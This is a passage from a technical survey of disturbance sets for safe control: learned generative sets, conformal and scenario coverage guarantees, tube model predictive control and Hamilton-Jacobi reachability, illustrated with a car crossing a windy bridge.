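Training a generative model controls its average error, but a robust design depends on the worst output in the ball. Wong and Kolter illustrate the difference with an error that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the average error under a standard Gaussian is only about 0.004. Random samples would almost never reveal the spike, but a worst-case search could find it.

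Their experiments show that a good average fit does not rule out such outputs. They trained two networks to reproduce the same known set, in which each pixel of a handwritten digit changes by up to 0.3. The networks approximated real samples about equally well, with errors of 0.25 and 0.27. A search inside the learned sets found errors as large as 0.65 for one network and 0.35 for the other.

The edge of the ball is especially risky because few training samples have codes there. For a flow with two components and 95% coverage, the latent density at the edge is 5% of the density at the centre. At the low end, the flows in the power study produced impossible negative values for renewable generation, which Wedemeyer and colleagues replaced with zero. An engineer can remove other outputs that break a known physical limit in the same way, but errors within the limits are harder to detect.

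### The cost of finding the worst case

For a polytope and a linear limit, a linear program finds the worst disturbance exactly. For a generative set, the usual method is gradient ascent in the latent space:

1. Choose a z in the ball and decode it into a disturbance.
2. Calculate how a small change in z would affect the harm.
3. Move z in the direction that increases the harm most, and return it to the ball if it has left.
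4. Repeat.

Wong and Kolter searched for the worst disturbance using 7 steps in training and 50 in testing. This search is fast enough for training classifiers, but it can stop at a disturbance that is not the worst, so it cannot prove that a controller is safe. Brenner and colleagues also use this kind of search, because an exact search in their problem would combine yes-or-no variables with products of unknowns. They report that planning a power system this way cost up to 8% less than planning with conventional sets.

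Wedemeyer and colleagues solve the search problem exactly with a mixed-integer nonlinear program. With only two disturbance components, the average solving time rose from 0.21 seconds for their smallest flow to 18.2 seconds for their largest, which had five blocks with 15 hidden units each. Solving was faster with the hypercube than with any flow. They limited the power study to three nodes because they could not solve some problems with larger grids in a reasonable time.

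The largest flow added 475 continuous variables to the search. The irrigation controller with polytope sets handled about nine times as many variables in little more than a second. The computers and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that the nonlinear network makes the search much harder. For a fast controller, an engineer could instead choose a grid of states and, for each state, decode many points of the ball in advance and fit a polytope around them. The controller could then use a linear program again, but the polytopes would fill in any hollows in the learned sets, and their coverage would need to be checked again.

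## What does a coverage guarantee promise?

Fitting a shape to data does not by itself limit how often new disturbances will fall outside it. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to size the set so that it reaches a stated coverage, without assuming a particular distribution. That coverage is an average, and it can be much lower for a particular log or state, or over a long run.

### Split conformal prediction

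The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the log into training data and n calibration samples.
2. Fit a shape to the training data and express it as a score, a number that is larger for more unusual disturbances. The score can be |w| for an interval, the kernel sum f(w) for a one-class polytope, or ‖z‖ for a flow run backwards from w.
3. Compute the score of every calibration sample.
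4. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where α is the permitted miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. Let W contain every disturbance whose score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, (n+1)(1−α) is 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. If the samples are bridge gusts and the score is |w|, q is 0.38 on average and W is about ±0.38. The four largest scores are above q, so up to four faulty sensor readings, however wrong, could not raise q above the largest genuine score.

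The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples doesn't change their joint probability. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties among the new gust's score and the 99 calibration scores, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100. For other values of n, rounding up can raise the coverage above 1 − α, but by at most 1/(n+1).

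With fewer than 19 samples, the rule for α = 0.05 requires a score beyond the largest one, so the threshold is infinite and W contains every possible disturbance.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the shape fits, but the engineer must fix the shape before looking at the calibration scores. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) warns that if the calibration data are also used to choose the shape, the number of discarded samples no longer determines the risk. It calls ignoring this the most common misuse of such certificates in predictive control.

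### Average coverage and confidence in one log

The 95% is an average over calibration logs as well as new gusts, but an engineer has only one log. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) gives the standard result for a single log. If q is the s-th largest of N scores, the probability that the finished set misses a new sample follows a Beta(s, N − s + 1) distribution. In the example this is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5%. However, 44% of logs produce a set that misses more than 5% of gusts, and 2.5% produce one that misses more than 10%.

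This is why the scenario bound has two parameters. ε limits the probability of a miss, and δ limits the probability that an unrepresentative log pushes the miss probability above ε. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the conformal threshold solves a scenario program that discards a fixed number of samples. Both guarantees therefore follow from the same beta distribution, which describes how the miss probability varies from log to log. The basic conformal guarantee gives the mean of this distribution, and the scenario guarantee limits its upper tail.

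An engineer who wants the two-parameter promise can choose a higher score as the threshold.

| Threshold, from 99 scores | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5th largest | 95% | 44% |
| 4th largest | 96% | 26% |
| 3rd largest | 97% | 12% |
| 2nd largest | 98% | 3.9% |
| Largest | 99% | 0.6% |

For ε = δ = 0.05, the second-largest score is enough. Shang and You's recalibration applies the same logic to 59 samples, for which the threshold must be the largest score. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) quotes a simpler correction, which replaces the permitted miss rate with ε − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). That value is negative, and so gives no usable threshold, until n reaches 600, whereas the exact distribution gives one with a much smaller log.

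### How an average hides the bridge

Suppose 90% of the car's calibration gusts come from the sheltered road and 10% from the bridge, and the engineer calibrates one interval for both. Every sheltered gust is within ±0.1, so the interval reaches 95% coverage overall once it covers half of the bridge gusts, which takes a half-width of 0.2. With enough data, the calibration is correct and the guarantee holds, but half of the bridge gusts are outside W.

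*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. Predictions that are right for 95% of patients could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right more often for everyone else.

Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at every state without assumptions. When states vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every state.

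A finite log can't rule out a sudden change in the wind. A second road could be identical to the first except for a gap a few centimetres wide between two buildings, where the wind is a hundred times stronger. A log of 99 gusts would almost certainly contain none from the gap, so it would look the same on either road. A method that guarantees coverage on both roads must therefore allow for enormous gusts at that spot even on the ordinary road. The gap could be anywhere and the wind arbitrarily strong, so the same argument applies at every position.

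A weaker requirement is 95% coverage for every group of states that makes up at least 10% of the data. A single interval with 99.5% overall coverage achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they are at most 5% of it. For the car, that interval is ±0.38. It covers 95% of bridge gusts but limits the planned offset on the sheltered road to ±0.24 instead of ±0.8. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size and every distribution.

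### Scaled scores, quantile regression and grouping

Practical methods use what the engineer knows or can estimate about where disturbances are large. A scaled score divides the residual's distance from its predicted value by an estimate of its typical size at that state:

score = |w − d̂(x)| / σ̂(x)

Calibration then gives the interval d̂(x) ± qσ̂(x), which widens where σ̂(x) is large. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) does this in several dimensions with a learned error covariance. Its predictive controller steers plans towards states where the calibrated error bound is small.

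Scaling gives equal coverage in both places only if the scale is right. Suppose the engineer uses σ̂ = 0.1 on the sheltered road but 0.2 on the bridge, where the correct value is 0.4. Calibration gives q = 1, so the bridge interval is ±0.2 and covers half of the gusts, no better than the single interval. Overall coverage is still exactly 95%, and the engineer can't detect the mistake from the calibration.

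Quantile regression estimates the lower and upper ends of the interval directly. A model trained on the log predicts, for each state, a value F_l(x) that 2.5% of disturbances should fall below and a value F_u(x) that 2.5% should exceed. The score is

max(F_l(x) − w, w − F_u(x))

which is negative inside the predicted interval and positive outside. The calibrated interval runs from F_l(x) − q to F_u(x) + q, so calibration can shrink it as well as widen it. Unlike a symmetric interval, it can reach further to the left than to the right. But q is the same at every state, so it can't repair a model that is wrong only on the bridge.

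Grouping calibrates each stretch of road separately. The guarantee holds on average within each group, however good or bad the set's shape is, because the proof applies to each group's samples separately. The impossibility result doesn't prevent this because the engineer chooses a few groups in advance instead of requiring coverage for every possible group.

| Calibration for 95%, with plentiful data | Sheltered set | Bridge set | Sheltered coverage | Bridge coverage |
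|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | ±0.2 | ±0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Scaled score, correct scale | ±0.095 | ±0.38 | 95% | 95% |
| Scaled score, bridge scale half the correct value | ±0.1 | ±0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Separate groups | ±0.095 | ±0.38 | 95% | 95% |

Grouping requires more data. Calibrating the bridge separately takes at least 19 samples from the bridge, which means about 190 samples in total if one in ten comes from there. An engineer who divides the road into 50 groups needs at least 19 samples from each. Grouping can also be combined with scaling, because a scaled score can follow gradual changes within each group.

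### Adaptive quantile intervals for a safety filter

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combine quantile regression with a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is zero or positive at safe states, and the controller keeps it from falling too quickly by requiring

h(x⁺) − (1 − γ)h(x) ≥ 0

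where γ is between 0 and 1. Noise makes the left-hand side uncertain. Zhou and colleagues build an interval for that single number instead of a set for w, and require its lower end to be at least zero.

They also adjust the permitted miss rate during operation, since samples from a moving robot may not be exchangeable. After step k the controller sets

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k)

where e_k is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers α_k by 0.0095, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances 19 hits.

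This rule guarantees a miss rate close to α over a long run, even if the noise changes. If α_k starts at 0.05, the rule guarantees average coverage of at least 94.4% over 1,000 steps but only 89% over 100. The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses occur, so all 50 misses in 1,000 steps could happen on the bridge. Intervals that contain every possible value at 95% of steps and no values at the rest would also meet the target.

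The simulations used a mobile robot and a planar quadrotor, each avoiding an obstacle under three kinds of noise. For each combination of robot and noise, Zhou and colleagues ran 100 trials with three controllers: one that ignored the noise, one that used conformal intervals based on the absolute prediction error, and one that used conformal quantile intervals. Both conformal controllers adjusted α_k. The ranges below span the three kinds of noise, and a negative h means a collision.

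| | Noise ignored | Absolute-error intervals | Quantile intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, safe trials | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot, smallest h | −0.128 to −0.026 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.006 to 0.012 |
| Quadrotor, safe trials | 40% to 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor, smallest h | −0.056 to −0.048 | 0.086 to 0.104 | 0.042 to 0.057 |

The quantile intervals let both vehicles pass closer to the obstacle without a collision. However, a hundred safe trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The noise had the same distribution at every position, so the trials didn't test whether the intervals widen where noise is stronger.

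As printed in the equations, the method trains the quantile models on the absolute difference between the real and predicted values, which is never negative, and adds the result to the prediction. The lower quantile would then lie above the prediction and tend to rise where noise is stronger, whereas a safety margin needs it to fall. This may be a misprint. The calibrated margin can compensate for it on average, but not at each state.

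### From one step to a whole run

The guarantees above apply to one step or to an average over steps, and the risk builds up over a run, as with the scenario bound. With 99% coverage per step and independent misses, the chance of 100 steps without a miss is about 37%. If misses are dependent, that chance can be anywhere from zero, when every run has exactly one miss, to 99%, when all the misses fall in 1% of runs.

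Control papers sometimes blur this distinction. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested a conformal bound on a real seven-joint robot arm. An observer estimates the disturbance from position measurements, and its error depends on how fast the disturbance changes. They bound that rate with a quantile of recent values in a sliding window.

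The arm had to keep its hand on one side of a virtual wall. It crossed the wall under a standard barrier function, and also when the observer was added without an error bound. With the sliding 90% bound, it stayed on the safe side and was less conservative than with fixed bounds computed from earlier data.

Liu and colleagues state that the hand stays in the safe region with probability at least 1 − α if the values in the window are exchangeable. But their bound applies to each step separately, and the controller runs 1,000 times a second, so 90% coverage permits about 100 misses every second. A miss doesn't necessarily cause a violation. The arm's success is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish a 90% chance of safety over a whole run. Exchangeability is also doubtful for values measured a millisecond apart, particularly when the disturbance is changing.

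### Dividing the error budget

One way to protect a whole run is to divide the permitted failure probability among its steps. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. For 95% coverage over 100 steps, each step can miss with probability 0.05%, so its set needs 99.95% coverage. The conformal rule then needs at least 1,999 calibration samples instead of 19.

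In *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) divide the allowed failure probability among time steps for a safety filter, which changes a controller's action only when necessary. Their disturbances are independent from step to step, so a failure probability of ε over N steps allows a failure probability of 1 − (1 − ε)^{1/N} at each step. In their 20-step simulation of a four-legged robot in a corridor, ε = 0.1 allows a failure probability of 0.53% per step, which they split equally between the two walls.

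State-dependent noise requires more samples. If the noise is the same in every state, the filter estimates its quantiles once. If it depends on the state, the filter needs a new estimate at each of the 20 steps. Any of these estimates could be wrong, so the engineer must also divide the confidence budget among them. With a total budget of 20% for bad estimates, the formula requires at least 876 samples in the first case and 2,015 in the second.

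They compared their filter with earlier conformal and scenario filters over 500 runs, using noise that was the same everywhere.

| Permitted failures over 20 steps | Samples | Filter | Observed failures | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,580 | Conformal | 5.8% | 1.05 s |
| 50% | 2,580 | Scenario | 0.4% | 4.9 ms |
| 50% | 2,580 | Teuwen and colleagues | 20.6% | 0.9 ms |
| 10% | 108,430 | Conformal | Stopped early | 31 min |
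| 10% | 108,430 | Scenario | 0% | 390 ms |
| 10% | 108,430 | Teuwen and colleagues | 3.8% | 1.3 ms |

A filter that fails far less often than permitted restricts the robot more than it has to, so fewer failures are not better here. The filter of Teuwen and colleagues came closest to the permitted rate but still failed less than half as often as allowed. They attribute about a factor of two in this gap to splitting the permitted failure rate equally between the walls, since the base controller drives the robot towards only one of them.

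The conformal filter was slow because it described the corridor with a quadratic function. This made the scores depend on the action being chosen, so the optimiser needed a binary variable for each sample. That doesn't mean conformal prediction is slow in general. Teuwen and colleagues used flat constraints, for which the quantiles don't depend on the action.

### Scoring whole trajectories

The alternative is to treat an entire trajectory as one calibration sample. Its score is the largest scaled error at any step, and the threshold bounds the scaled error at every step of a new trajectory with probability 1 − α. The trajectories must be exchangeable, but the steps within each one can depend on each other in any way.

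The reduction in set size depends on the correlation between steps. Suppose a gust is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the target is 95% coverage over all 100 steps together. Dividing the 5% failure probability equally among the steps gives a half-width of 3.48σ, whatever the correlation. Scoring whole trajectories gives almost the same half-width, 3.47σ, if the steps are independent, but only 1.96σ if one gust persists unchanged. Calafiore explains the reduction by noting that a trajectory that is extreme at many steps uses up one discarded sample, not one for every step.

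This method suits linear systems. If the steering law acts on the error e, the error evolves as e⁺ = A_K e + w, where A_K is a fixed matrix and w is the disturbance. This equation does not depend on the plan, so an engineer can replay recorded disturbances through it to obtain valid error trajectories before choosing a plan.

*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) does this for a predictive controller. It uses 250 of 750 disturbance trajectories to estimate the covariance of the error at each time step, and the other 500 for calibration. A trajectory's score is its largest Mahalanobis distance over all time steps, which measures the error in standard deviations while accounting for correlations between components. The threshold gives an ellipsoid for every step, and the controller tightens its limits by those ellipsoids.

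Replanning could break the guarantee, because the trajectories used for calibration all start with zero error and run without interruption. Vogel and colleagues avoid this by starting each new plan from the previously planned state, not the measured one. The real error then continues along a single trajectory like those used for calibration, so the proof covers the whole run. The measured state affects only the cost function.

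An inverted pendulum was simulated with a coverage target of 90% over 100 steps. When the controller saw only noisy position measurements, the calibrated region contained 92.3% of new error trajectories, and the pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of 1,000 runs. The 99% is higher because an error outside the region breaks a limit only if the pendulum is already close to one. With full state measurements, the average value of the cost function was 1.9% lower than with the policy of Vlahakis and colleagues, which plans once for all 100 steps.

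Vogel and colleagues also found their regions much smaller than ones that divide the error budget, but they computed the latter with Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst distribution with a given covariance. Dividing the budget over the 120 steps they calibrated requires a radius of 49 standard deviations under Chebyshev's inequality, but only about 3.8 if the errors are Gaussian. Chebyshev's inequality therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the gap.

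### Calibrating disturbances or errors

Vlahakis and colleagues compared two ways to calibrate. The direct method scores error trajectories. The indirect method scores disturbance sequences to get an ellipsoid W that contains all 100 disturbances in a new sequence with 95% probability, then finds a robust positively invariant set for W. Only the indirect method produces a disturbance set, but it is more cautious because the design must withstand every sequence that stays in W, including those that push in the worst direction at every step.

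In a simulation with 100 training and 100 calibration sequences, the direct method kept the state within its limits in 99.11% of 10,000 runs, and the indirect method did so in all 10,000. Both exceeded the 95% target.

The scenario method needed 5,739 sequences and over an hour of computing for the same example. Comparing this with 100 calibration sequences isn't quite fair, since the scenario method's guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for the particular log, while calibration with 100 sequences guarantees only average coverage. But calibration still needs far fewer sequences when the guarantees match, since taking the largest of 135 scores gives 95% coverage with 99.9% confidence. It needs fewer because it adjusts only one number, whereas the scenario method chooses the whole control policy from the same samples.

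Calafiore calibrates a tube over the planning horizon and restarts it from the measured state at each update. This fits standard tube-based predictive control, but each guarantee covers only one horizon. To cover a longer run, he adds up the risks of the updates, so 100 updates at 0.1% each give a total risk of up to 10%. In his simulations, the tube tightened the limits less than dividing the risk budget within the horizon did, and the controller remained safe.

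Trajectory coverage is still an average over trajectories. If one trip in 20 crosses the bridge, a tube with 95% coverage could fail on every bridge trip. Calafiore again groups the data and calibrates separately for each operating condition, so the engineer needs enough complete trips across the bridge.

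## How does a robust controller use the set?

A robust controller uses W to decide which plans it may follow. The designer can then prove that if the run starts in a state the design accepts, and each disturbance w_t lies in W(x_t), the system stays within its limits at every step. The proof covers every sequence of disturbances in the set, including the most harmful one, and needs no probabilities. The guarantee does not apply to a run in which even one disturbance falls outside the set.

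The chance that a run stays within its limits is therefore at least the chance that all its disturbances stay in the set W, which trajectory coverage measures. The chance of staying within the limits can be much higher, because a disturbance outside W often doesn't break them. For example, if the car's designer assumes bridge gusts of up to 0.36, the design allows for an error of up to 0.72. A real gust of 0.4 pushes the error past 0.72 only if the error was already above 0.64.

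### Robust positively invariant sets

Tube predictive control relies on the earlier split of the state into a planned part z and an error e, with e⁺ = A_K e + w. The designer looks for a robust positively invariant set S, which the error never leaves:

A_K S ⊕ W ⊆ S

The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. For the car, A_K is 0.5 and S is an interval ±b. If the gusts reach w̄, the condition is 0.5b + w̄ ≤ b, so the smallest possible half-width is

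b = w̄/(1 − 0.5)

This gives the earlier limits of 0.2 on the sheltered road and 0.8 on the bridge.

When the error has several components, the smallest invariant set is the infinite sum W ⊕ A_K W ⊕ A_K² W ⊕ …, which often has no finite description. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* uses a standard approximation. The designer finds a number of steps r after which the steering law has shrunk W enough that A_K^r W fits inside ρW, for some ρ below 1. The set is then

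S = (1/(1 − ρ)) · (W ⊕ A_K W ⊕ … ⊕ A_K^(r−1) W)

S is invariant because multiplying it by A_K and adding W gives a set that lies inside S. The multiplication turns each term of S into the next, and the last becomes A_K^r W/(1 − ρ), which fits inside ρW/(1 − ρ). Adding W to ρW/(1 − ρ) gives W/(1 − ρ), the first term of S. For the car, r = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so S = 2W, which is the smallest invariant set. In general, the formula gives a set somewhat larger than the smallest one.

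### Tube predictive control step by step

With S computed in advance, the controller works as follows:

1. Tighten every limit by the largest effect that an error in S can have on it. For the lane, |x| ≤ 1 becomes |z| ≤ 1 − b. Steering limits tighten too, because correcting errors uses some of the available steering.
2. Measure x and choose a starting point z for the plan such that x − z is in S.
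3. Choose the planned inputs for the next N steps that minimise the cost while z stays within the tightened limits.
4. Check that z would also stay within them after step N, when the fixed steering law takes over. A finite number of further checks is enough to cover all later steps.
5. Apply the first input, then repeat from step 2.

The controller must solve a new problem at every step, so the designer also needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. The proof reuses the old plan. The plan's next point, z⁺, is still an acceptable starting point because the new error, A_K e + w, lies in S whenever w lies in W. The rest of the plan already meets the tightened limits.

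A rigid tube has the same cross-section S at every step. This is stricter than necessary just after a measurement, when the controller could start the plan at the measured state with no error. A homothetic tube, which Gao and colleagues use, multiplies S by a scale factor that can change at each step. On the bridge, the error bound then starts at 0 and grows to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 over the next three steps. The planned offset can be up to 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two, compared with 0.2 at every step for a rigid tube.

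### Entering and leaving the bridge

A state-dependent set also makes the tube's width vary. If the car arrives at the bridge with an error of up to 0.2, the error bound starts at 0.2, and each gust on the bridge changes it from b to 0.5b + 0.4.

| Bridge gusts so far | Error bound | Planned offset with W(s) | Planned offset with ±0.4 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | ±0.8 | ±0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.2 |
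| 2 | 0.65 | ±0.35 | ±0.2 |
| 3 | 0.725 | ±0.275 | ±0.2 |
| Many | 0.8 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |

After a long bridge, the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275 over the first three sheltered steps. The car therefore has up to four times as much room on the sheltered road with the state-dependent set, and some extra room on the bridge. It can now pass the parked van, which requires an offset of 0.5.

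These savings depend on the learned set changing in the right place. If the set puts the start of the bridge one step too late, the controller may plan an offset of 0.8 where only 0.5 is safe. If the car's position along the road is uncertain, the controller must allow for bridge gusts as soon as any possible position is on the bridge.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a game

A tube design fixes the steering law in advance, but another law might keep the car safe in more situations. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers every input at every state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from unsafe states and the disturbance tries to drive it into them. At each instant, the disturbance can respond to the input the controller has just chosen. Real wind does not react to steering, but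 this rule makes the controller prepare for the worst possible gust for its chosen input.

Let l(x) measure the distance to the nearest limit, so that l = 1 − |x| for the lane. The value V(x) is the smallest l that the system will reach from x if both sides play as well as they can. The safe set contains every state where V(x) ≥ 0. Fisac and colleagues set V equal to l at a final time T and work backwards by solving

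0 = min { l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_{w ∈ W(x)} (∂V/∂x) · f(x, u, w) }

where f is the rate of change of the state. The first term ensures that V never exceeds the present distance to a limit. The second gives the controller its best input against the worst disturbance. If a safe set exists, V stops changing inside it as T increases.

W(x) appears in the inner minimisation, so each state uses its own disturbance set. The solution covers all states at once, which also deals with the circular problem described earlier.

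A discrete-time version of this game can be solved by hand. Replace the fixed steering law with x⁺ = x + u + w, and let the car steer sideways by at most 0.3 per step. Let M be the largest distance from the middle of the lane at which the car is still safe. A bridge gust can push the car outwards by 0.4 and steering can recover only 0.3, so M must be 0.1 smaller before the gust than after it. With k bridge gusts to come, M is 1 − 0.1k.

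If the car meets five gusts on the bridge, it must therefore arrive within 0.5 of the middle of the lane. On the sheltered road before the bridge, steering can move the car 0.2 further per step than the gusts can, so the limit is 0.7 one step before the bridge and 0.9 two steps before it. Earlier than that, the car can safely be anywhere in the lane. The safe set therefore narrows before the bridge, even though the gusts on that stretch are still small.

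The car can cross at most seven gusts safely. To survive an eighth, it would have to start from a position where a gust of 0.4 in either direction leaves it within 0.3 of the middle, and no such position exists. If the designer instead assumed gusts of ±0.4 along the whole road, the game would have no sheltered stretch and no state would be safe. The steering law that halves the error does worse than the game's solution. With an initial error of up to 0.2, it can guarantee safety through only one bridge gust, because two can produce an error of 0.65, and halving that takes 0.325 of steering, more than the car can apply.

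The value function also determines when the safety controller intervenes. Inside the safe set, Fisac and colleagues let any other controller act, including one that is still learning. At the boundary, the safety controller takes over and applies the input that maximises the inner minimum.

### The cost in high dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis requires a lot of computation in high dimensions because the usual method computes V on a grid. Herbert and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter with ten state components and 50 grid points for each, or about 10¹⁷ points in total. At their estimate of 0.001 seconds per point, the calculation would take about three million years.

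Splitting the model into two parts with four components each and a third with two reduced the largest grid to about six million points. The split is exact only if the parts are independent or suitably linked. For other systems, Bansal and colleagues describe methods that treat a state component of one part as a disturbance in another. This keeps the result safe but enlarges the disturbance set, so the controller becomes more cautious.

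Herbert and colleagues use two shortcuts to speed up updates. Starting from the previous value function saves more time than the other shortcut, cutting an update from 3.1 hours to 22 minutes. Neither shortcut can make the safe set too large, because earlier work proved that the calculation converges to an exact or a cautious answer from such starting points.

Tube methods for linear systems avoid the grid. In a car-following simulation, the controller in *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* took between 0.06 and 0.09 seconds per step on average, whether it had 400 or 3,200 disturbance samples. A scenario controller slowed from 0.14 to 2.27 seconds over the same range. The tube controller receives only the learned set, whose description does not grow with the number of samples.

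### Why a larger set can only shrink the safe set

Suppose a controller can keep the system in a region M under every disturbance in W₁. The same inputs will keep it there under every disturbance in any subset W₂ of W₁. Every state that is safe under W₁ is therefore safe under W₂, so enlarging the disturbance set can never enlarge the set of safe states.

The loss can be much larger than the change in W. In the steering game, if the assumed bridge gusts are a quarter stronger, the longest bridge that the car can cross shrinks by more than half.

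| Assumed bridge gusts | Longest safe bridge |
|---|---|
| ±0.3 | Any length |
| ±0.4 | 7 gusts |
| ±0.5 | 3 gusts |
| ±0.6 | 2 gusts |

The same effect appears when a learned set grows as more data is logged. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* tests its controller from states at the same relative position near the edge of its feasible region. The relative speed at that edge was 6.84 with a set learned from 10 samples and 6.23 with one learned from 5,000. The larger log left fewer feasible starting states, but the excluded states had been feasible only because the set learned from the smaller log understated the disturbance.

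Fisac and colleagues prove a stronger result for continuous time. A trajectory can leave M only by crossing its boundary, so the disturbance set needs to be correct only there. If W(x) contains the true disturbance everywhere on one level set V(x) = α, with α ≥ 0, the safety controller can keep the system inside the region V(x) ≥ α, even when W(x) is wrong elsewhere. This result does not apply to the car example, which is in discrete time, because a single gust can take the car from well inside the region to well outside it. The set must therefore be correct at every state in the region that the car might visit.

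### Sets that grow during operation

A controller that keeps learning can change its disturbance set after every step. Recomputing the tube each time would be slow, but *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* avoids this when each learned set is a shrunken and shifted copy of a known outer set W. If S is the tube for W, then the tube for αW shifted by y is αS shifted by (I − A_K)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix.

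For the bridge, the outer set ±0.6 has a tube of ±1.2. The set fitted earlier to gusts from −0.30 to 0.38 is 0.04 ± 0.34, so α = 0.567 and y = 0.04. The new tube is 0.08 ± 0.68, or −0.60 to 0.76. The planned offset can then lie between −0.40 and 0.24.

When the disturbance set grows, a feasible problem can become infeasible. Suppose an obstacle on the bridge requires a planned offset of 0.22, which this tube allows. If the next gust is 0.395, the upper end of the tube moves to 0.79, the largest permitted offset falls to 0.21, and the controller has no feasible plan. The original plan was never safe against every real gust, because gusts can reach 0.4, which allows an offset of only 0.2. But the gust that reveals this may come while the system is already passing the obstacle.

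Both *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* and Gao and colleagues therefore prove only a probabilistic form of recursive feasibility. If the problem is feasible now, then with confidence 1 − δ it is feasible at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The usual proof applies when the new disturbance falls inside the learned set, because the set then doesn't change. The proof doesn't cover a disturbance outside the set, which has probability at most ε.

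For each log size, *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* also measures how often its controller met all the limits in 300 simulated 20-step runs. The starting states were close to the edge of the feasible region, where failure was most likely. The last column applies the paper's theorem with δ = 0.005.

| Initial samples | Runs that met all limits | ε for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | No guarantee |
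| 100 | 100% | 0.115 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.058 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.002 |

The published values of ε are about 27% lower than those from the theorem's formula, because the calculation puts the number of state components inside the logarithm, whereas the theorem adds it outside. With 10 samples, the theorem's formula gives a value above 1, which provides no guarantee. With 200 samples, the risk summed over 20 steps also exceeds 1, yet every run succeeded.

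The homothetic-tube controller of Gao and colleagues took 0.24 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.41 for the rigid-tube controller. The rigid-tube controller has to recalculate how many future steps to check whenever its set changes, but Gao and colleagues prove that, for their growing sets, the number found at the start is always enough. A homothetic controller with a fixed set took 0.03 seconds, so learning made each step take eight times as long.

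They also show that if the problem is feasible when the learned set contains the whole support of the disturbance, it stays feasible from then on. A set fitted tightly to the samples rarely contains the whole support, but the confidence support described earlier does so with a chosen probability if the assumed family of distributions is correct.

### Sets that shrink during operation

Alternatively, the controller can start with an outer bound that contains every possible disturbance and remove only those that new data rule out. The new set then lies inside the old one, so A_K S ⊕ W ⊆ S still holds and the old plan remains valid. The control problem remains feasible as long as the initial bound is correct and the prediction model and steering law stay the same.

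Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, apply this to linear systems with unknown matrices A and B. Their controller predicts with estimates Â and B̂, so the disturbance includes the resulting model error:

w = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + d

Some methods assume a known bound on the external disturbance d and use data only to learn about the matrices A and B. Set-membership estimation narrows the set of candidate matrices, which reduces the possible model error.

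A robust controller can tighten the disturbance set further by considering only the states that the system can reach. Starting from the measured state, it computes a set X_i that contains every state possible i steps later, and bounds the disturbance at that step over X_i instead of over all permitted states. For the car with an uncertain steering factor, the disturbance at error e is at most 0.1 + 0.0475|e|, which gives a bound of 0.1475 for the whole lane. If the error can reach only 0.2 by the next step, the bound for that step is 0.1095.

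The benefit fades quickly along the plan, because X_i allows for every permitted input, including inputs that are not in the plan. In Dey and Bhasin's simulated example, each state component can reach any permitted value within two steps, while the plan covers ten. The controller recomputes these sets after each measurement, so the first steps of every new plan still benefit.

Updating the estimates Â and B̂ can leave the controller's problem without a solution, even when the set of candidates shrinks, because the old plan relied on the old model. When this happens, Dey and Bhasin's controller returns to the previous estimates and steering law, and enlarges the set of candidates just enough to include the old model.

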